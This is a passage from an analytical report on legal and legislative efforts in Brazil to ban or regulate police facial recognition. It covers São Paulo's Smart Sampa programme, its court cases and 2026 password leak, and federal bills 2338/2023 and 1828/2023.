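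The city had not responded to the complaint when the story appeared. On its website it defended Smart Sampa as a way to bring traffic control, civil defence, ambulances and the municipal guard onto one platform, and to make schools and health clinics safer. The city could have pursued most of these reasonable aims without facial recognition.

The official gazette of 30 November published a corrected tender without the words "colour" and "*vadiagem*". On 2 December, three days before the planned auction, the city suspended the tender.

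Timing alone does not show that the complaint caused either change. It probably came too late to cause the correction, because Idec and Lapin filed it on the day the correction appeared in the gazette, and officials must have drafted the text before then. The campaign's protest eight days earlier is a more likely influence. The complaint could have contributed to the suspension two days later, but the city said only that it wanted to remove "any and every doubt" about the programme, and there were several sources of doubt by then. Idec both belonged to the campaign and signed the complaint, so it can fairly claim part of the pressure on the city, though nobody has shown that it forced the change.

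The correction may have achieved less than it seemed to. The original list of search characteristics ended with "other characteristics", and the tender had paired *vadiagem* with *permanência* (remaining in a place). If the city deleted only the two offending words, operators could still search for people by appearance, and the software could still flag someone for standing around.

### The injunction of May 2023

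The city revived the tender the following year and set an auction for 23 May 2023. This time Silvia Ferraro and other politicians from the left-wing party PSOL sued, not Idec. They brought a popular action, which lets citizens challenge unlawful acts of public authorities, and argued that the system would discriminate by race and gender.

Pires suspended the auction on 18 May. He accepted, in the city's favour, that the technology could help public bodies share information and respond faster, but weighed this against the risk that it would reproduce racism. He cited the 2019 figure on the race of people arrested, which cannot show whether the software makes mistakes.

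Pires's argument about the presumption of innocence is more interesting. Brazilian courts presume that official acts are legitimate until someone shows otherwise. When a public system names a person as a suspect, the accusation benefits from that presumption and from the common belief that computers are neutral. Pires thought the accused would in effect have to prove the machine wrong. The concern is real, though it is greater when a match serves as evidence of a crime than when officers use it to find someone with a warrant and can check that person's documents.

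Pires then came close to the campaign's legal argument, holding that the city could not choose what to buy until a law had settled how it might process the data and how to weigh security against fundamental rights. But he also wrote that there was no definitive obstacle to using the technology. His decision therefore supports the campaign's demand for a law, but not its demand for a ban.

The injunction lasted only a few days. The TJSP let the city proceed and the auction moved to 26 May, according to Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras* (2023). The reporting judge, whom J1 Diário names as Paola Lorena, found "no substantiated evidence" that the cameras would worsen social and racial discrimination. Biometric Update's *São Paulo to proceed with citywide facial recognition program* quotes this finding but mistakenly presents her as speaking for the city.

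When she made her finding, the city had not yet bought the system, so nobody could have had evidence of what it did to people in São Paulo. The lack of evidence therefore does not show that the system is fair. Her finding also does not settle Pires's other point, that a law should come before the purchase. But it does show that a court might not accept studies of other systems as proof against this one. A new lawsuit could use the city's own figures for people whom police took to a station by mistake.

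### From 20,000 cameras to 58,000

The city signed the contract in August 2023 (Rápido no Ar) and launched the programme in 2024. By February 2025 it had more than 23,000 cameras. In October 2026 Prefeitura de São Paulo gave the number as 50,000, while *Prefeitura de SP investiga vazamento de câmeras do Smart Sampa* (Grandi, 2026) put it at more than 58,000. The system combines public and private cameras, which may explain part of the difference. It costs about R$10 million a month to run, or R$120 million a year. In 2022 the city had estimated R$70 million for a system about a third of the size.

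Idec played a smaller role in this period. Before the 2025 carnival, the human rights unit of the state Public Defenders' Office wrote to the city about the risks of using facial recognition at street parties, including racial profiling and deterring people from gathering. City officials and legislators then attacked the unit, according to Rede Liberdade's *Nota de apoio ao Núcleo Especializado de Cidadania e Direitos Humanos* (2025). Four other organisations led this statement defending the unit, and Idec was one of dozens of supporters.

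Other groups have used Idec's work. In 2021, after state legislators approved a bill on facial recognition in metro and suburban train stations, LAPIN's *Nota Técnica PL 865/2019* (2021) urged a full veto. Artigo 19's *Carta Aberta sobre o Projeto de Lei nº 865/19* (2021) cited the early order against ViaQuatro as a sign that such a law would lead to more litigation and waste public money. There seems to be no public record of Idec taking action against Muralha Paulista, the state government's surveillance programme.

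### The leaked passwords

On 20 October 2026 the news site UOL revealed that 181 Smart Sampa logins and passwords had been in a public online repository for about 11 months. Crobelatti reports that the repository also held the registration details of more than 6,000 security agents and instructions for copying the platform's interface. Outsiders could use this material to watch the cameras, including those in nurseries, schools and hospitals. They could also look up people's names, taxpayer numbers and number plates, and enter data into the system.

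The city denied any technical failure. It blamed one employee among the more than 7,500 people with authorised access, suspended him and had the repository taken down. According to Grandi, it also introduced exclusive passwords and two-factor authentication, and noted that the municipal audit court oversees the programme. But an employee's misconduct does not rule out a security failure, because the leaked passwords would have been much less useful if the city had already required a second code at login.

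The CNDH asked for Smart Sampa's suspension on 28 October. It argued that shared and predictable passwords made it impossible to tell who had used the system, and that the authorities' controls had failed to find the leak before the press did. The council thought outsiders could have followed police officers home or seen whom lawyers and journalists met. It did not report that anyone had done so, but unreliable access records would make such misuse hard to detect.

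On 3 November, Alves (2026), in *Prefeitura de SP abre investigação sobre vazamento de dados sigilosos*, reported that the city was investigating a flaw that had exposed images from 17,000 cameras for five days. On 13 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026) reported that the police had begun their own inquiry into Smart Sampa's failures.

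The leak gives opponents a better case than they had in 2022 or 2023. A court could no longer dismiss concerns about the danger as premature, and if the ANPD is right that data protection principles apply, poor security can make a programme unlawful regardless of the missing law. The city would answer that it has fixed the problem, and a judge who believed it might only order audits. The CNDH recommended that prosecutors bring a public civil action against the city. Idec could bring one itself but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

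## How have lawmakers responded to the demand for a ban?

While Idec and its allies were suing the São Paulo Metro, they also asked legislators to pass a ban, starting with cities and states. In 2022 Idec, CESeC, the digital rights group Coding Rights and MediaLab.UFRJ, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, drafted a model bill and contacted legislators around the country to find sponsors. They called the campaign #SaiDaMinhaCara ("Get Out of My Face"). On 21 June 2022, 50 state deputies and city councillors from several parties introduced versions of the bill in 12 states and the Federal District, Brasil de Fato reported.

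Three deputies from the left-wing parties PCdoB and PSOL introduced the São Paulo state version, Bill 385/2022. It would stop public authorities from acquiring, possessing, receiving, developing or using facial recognition technology, or any information derived from it, and from hiring others to do so. Without the clause on derived information, police could leave the matching to a private company and receive its alerts.

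The quoted clause is broader than the campaign's stated aim. Pablo Nunes of CESeC told Brasil de Fato that the bills concentrated on public spaces, where he thought the technology violated the most rights. He treated other uses, such as checking the face of someone who presents a travel card, as a separate problem. Read literally, the clause would also stop a public transport agency from making that one-to-one check. A legislator who wanted only to stop the police from searching crowds might have hesitated to support it.

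### The limits of a local ban

Campaigners had foreign precedents for seeking local bans first. In an article for Brasil de Fato days before the October 2022 elections, Iara Moura, a coordinator of the media-rights group Intervozes and a member of Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira, cited bans in San Francisco, Oakland and Boston. Those cities run their own police departments, but Brazil's main police forces answer to state governors. A city ban in São Paulo could therefore have stopped Smart Sampa, which the city runs, but not the state police's cameras on the same streets.

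None of the bills seems to have become law. Fifty sponsors was a respectable start for a campaign by a few organisations, but they are a small share of Brazil's tens of thousands of city councillors and state deputies, and a legislature does not have to act on a bill that a member introduces.

Moura's article gives some idea of why a majority was hard to find. She was responding to Capitão Wagner, a candidate for governor of Ceará, who had promised facial recognition in public and private institutions to identify criminals. His two main rivals, one from the left-wing Workers' Party, had not promised this, but both proposed using data and intelligence systems against crime. Bahia, an early and heavy user of facial recognition, has had Workers' Party governors the whole time it has used the technology. Campaigners therefore can't count on the left to oppose the cameras.

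Legislators also had little official evidence. Nunes said that the police forces CESeC had questioned did not record how many people their systems identified correctly or wrongly, how many people officers stopped or how many faces the cameras captured. The lack of records helped campaigners argue that the police were acting without basic controls, but it also left the campaign relying on a few figures from Rio and Bahia.

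*Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?* compares #SaiDaMinhaCara and Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira with a third campaign for a ban, Sem Câmera na Minha Cara ("No Camera in My Face"). The researchers examined documents and campaign materials, interviewed members, and found that the three groups shared many strategies, talked to each other regularly and focused on mobilising people online. The main challenge was reaching people who are rarely online, who are among the chief targets of the surveillance. The researchers suggest working with neighbourhood organisations.

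That is a serious weakness for a campaign that needs votes in city councils, where a neighbourhood association may have more influence than a social media campaign. But a study that relies on the campaigns' own documents and members cannot show how much their methods influenced legislators. Even a campaign with stronger local roots might have failed, because supporters of facial recognition could promise that it would catch fugitives.

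### An AI bill that forbids and then permits

In Congress, the campaigners tried to add their ban on facial recognition in public security to Bill 2338/2023, which would regulate artificial intelligence in general and, like the European Union's AI Act, sorts systems by the risk they pose. A commission of jurists that did the preparatory work for the bill in 2022 had already heard the call for the ban.

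In July 2024 Coalizão Direitos na Rede published an open letter urging Congress to pass the bill and add such a ban, extending it to criminal justice. According to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*, the coalition accused technology companies of delaying the vote with last-minute amendments and of organising foreign trips and private events for senators. Companies argued that regulation would hold back innovation and burden start-ups. That argument is about the bill as a whole and has little to do with whether police should scan crowds, but delaying the bill also delayed any ban in it.

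Biometric Update also noted that the authorities had used facial recognition to identify people who stormed federal buildings in Brasília in January 2023. Supporters can present this as a defence of democracy, while the coalition sees it as a reminder that the same tool can identify people at a peaceful demonstration.

The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on it in April 2025 (O Jacaré, *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, 2025). Senators partly met the coalition's demand by classing real-time biometric identification in public spaces as an "excessive risk", the category for uses the law would forbid. But they listed exceptions to the ban in article 13, item VII.

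In a December statement, Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), the coalition and Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira object that the exceptions cover every current use of the technology in Brazilian policing and criminal prosecution. If so, the police could keep using it as they do now, under a law that nominally forbids it.

They add that the bill provides no system of oversight for the excepted uses, which could leave those uses worse regulated than less dangerous ones. A law built on levels of risk usually applies detailed duties, such as impact assessments, to systems that are risky but allowed. Forbidden systems need no such duties because nobody may run them. An excepted system is no longer forbidden, so unless the drafters also place it under the duties for permitted systems, it may be subject to neither the ban nor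 those duties. The coalition calls this a regulatory vacuum.

In late November 2025, the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, said that the Senate's text would be "too restrictive", according to Ground News' *Facial Recognition* (2025). According to Transparência Brasil, his reason was that restricting facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security.

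Ribeiro and the coalition can hardly both be right if they are talking about the purposes for which police may use the technology. Either the exceptions cover what the police now do, and Ribeiro has little to fear, or they leave something out. Both could be right if the exceptions allow all the current purposes but attach conditions that would slow the police down, since Ribeiro would then be objecting to the conditions and the coalition to the purposes. Ribeiro would have a stronger case if he named a search that the police now make and that the Senate's text would prevent.

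### From a ban to controls and limits

In December 2025, the coalition asked Ribeiro for less than it had wanted before. It had demanded a total ban on facial recognition in public security in the 2022 open letter, and still wanted one in July 2024. In the new statement, the signatories asked Ribeiro to create "mechanisms to regulate the use" of facial recognition in public spaces and to add controls and limits to the bill.

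Their arguments were no milder than before. They write that matching everyone's face against criminal databases imposes a collective "penalty of suspicion" and is clearly unconstitutional. They point out that the state may have to compensate people the police wrongly stop, and describe a public servant whom police took from a racial equality conference in Rio to a police station after a false match.

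The signatories also object to the spending, an argument that may appeal to legislators who don't share their view of privacy. In Goiás, newly opened companies with no evident expertise won contracts worth millions, and governments often buy these systems without competitive bidding. Bahia has spent R$600 million on facial recognition since 2019. The signatories cite an estimate by CESeC's project O Panóptico that this money could have bought 1,500 ambulances, among other things. The estimate illustrates the size of the sum, but it doesn't show that the state would have spent the money on health.

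The request does not quite fit the reasoning. If comparing every passer-by with a list is itself unconstitutional, regulation can't make it lawful, and would be enough only if the problem lay in how the police use the technology. The signatories also want an impact assessment, independent studies and public consultation before any policy based on facial recognition, which would make little sense if they thought no such policy could ever be lawful.

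The campaigners may have changed their minds. In May 2025, CESeC, which helped write the model ban in 2022, joined the federal public defenders in recommending a specific national law to regulate the technology, with standard protocols and regular independent audits, O Jacaré reported. In São Paulo, operators catch many of the false positives before a patrol goes out, which could reasonably have made a regulated system seem more tolerable than it did in 2022.

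It seems more likely, however, that the signatories still wanted a ban and asked for limits as a fallback. They were responding to a rapporteur who wanted to loosen a text that already contained wide exceptions, and he was unlikely to accept a total ban. They did not withdraw their earlier demand, and a "limit" on mass surveillance could still mean prohibiting it.

Asking for rules as a fallback still makes the demand for a ban easier to resist. In 2022 the signatories wrote that no legal or technical protection could remove the threat, but a deputy who supports the cameras can now reply that the campaigners themselves have asked for rules, and offer some. To keep both positions, the campaigners would need to say which controls they would accept only as a temporary improvement, and whether any controls would be enough for them to drop their demand for a ban.

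Idec did not sign the December statement in its own name. The two collective signatories are the campaign and the coalition. Idec shares some responsibility for the position as a member of the coalition, but the statement is weak evidence that Idec itself now prefers regulation to a ban.

### A bill that starts from permission

Another bill, which would authorise facial recognition cameras in stations, train carriages, streets and public offices across Brazil, has since moved further. Rodrigo Gambale, a deputy from São Paulo, wrote the bill, numbered 1828/2023. According to the Chamber's agenda for the week of 29 June, Câmara dos Deputados' *Pauta prevista* (2026), the public security committee approved a version, and in August 2025 deputies voted to treat the bill as urgent, which lets the full Chamber vote without waiting for the remaining committees. Four of those committees, including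 the one on the constitution and justice, had yet to give an opinion when the bill reached the agenda.

Isnaldo Bulhões Jr., whom the Chamber appointed as rapporteur in April 2026, wrote a substitute text. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026) summarised it on 10 July, before the vote:

- Public bodies could use the cameras in bus, railway and metro stations, inside carriages, on public roads and in public buildings.
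- They would have to be transparent, keep the data secure and respect fundamental rights, and could not carry out mass surveillance.
- A human being would have to intervene in the process.
- A search for a missing person would require a formal request from a relative or a competent authority, would last for a fixed period and would have to be open to audit.
- Public bodies and transport concessionaires could make agreements to modernise and connect their systems.

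The prohibition of mass surveillance is the most important of these limits and the hardest to interpret. If scanning every passer-by counts as mass surveillance, the bill forbids what it authorises, so its supporters must mean something narrower, perhaps tracking people's movements or storing faces that produce no match. Without a clear definition, the police would decide what the phrase means until a court overruled them.

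A rule requiring human intervention would probably change little in São Paulo, where operators already check every alert and still miss some mistakes. It would help more in places without such checks, as long as it specified who must review an alert, what they must compare and what happens if they skip the review.

The rules for missing people are more precise, and they would suit searches for fugitives too. A fixed time limit would force the police to remove old names, and in São Paulo, outdated warrants led police to take people to a station by mistake more often than misidentifications did. Câmara dos Deputados mentions no comparable rule for wanted people, which is odd, since a mistake in a search for a fugitive is much more likely to lead police to take an innocent person away.

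The Chamber passed the bill between that July summary and the end of August. The Senate registered its arrival on 1 September 2026 under a new title, which covers general rules for facial recognition and other automated biometric identification by public bodies and operators of essential public services (Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026)). The change from "authorises" to "general rules" sounds more cautious, although a title has little force by itself. The bill was last recorded as awaiting referral within the Senate.

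Neither Idec nor the coalition seems to have published a position on Bill 1828. This is surprising, because the campaign's main legal argument is that no specific law exists, and the bill could become that law. Opponents would then have to argue that the new law was disproportionate or unconstitutional, which is harder. The bill also covers operators of essential services, such as metro companies, which Idec has twice taken to court.

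Bill 2338 has moved more slowly. In June 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, had delayed the vote because deputies were still drafting their text and needed to talk to the Senate first. The deputies had reason to seek agreement, since any changes they make go back to the senators. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026).

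As of early December 2026, neither bill appears to have become law. Bill 2338 still seems to need a vote in the Chamber, and Bill 1828 a vote in the Senate. The police would probably keep their cameras under either bill. If Congress passed both, judges might have to reconcile a law that forbids real-time identification, with exceptions, and another that permits it, with limits.

### Idec's campaign of June 2026

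In June 2026, while both bills were before the Chamber, Idec launched its own campaign to have facial biometrics regulated, according to Brasil de Fato's *Como suas fotos são armazenadas?* (2026). Its name, "Quem Vê Cara Não Vê Permissão" ("Seeing a Face Is Not Seeing Permission"), plays on a Brazilian proverb that you can see someone's face but not their heart. Idec wants to make people aware of their rights as more companies and institutions use the technology.

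It is unclear whether the campaign covers policing. The emphasis on permission suggests that Idec mainly has commercial and everyday uses in mind. If so, the call for regulation is consistent with the distinction Idec has long made between private and police use. But Idec is asking for rules on facial biometrics in the same month that the Chamber is considering rules for police cameras. Deputies could easily miss the distinction, and Idec would do well to state it explicitly.
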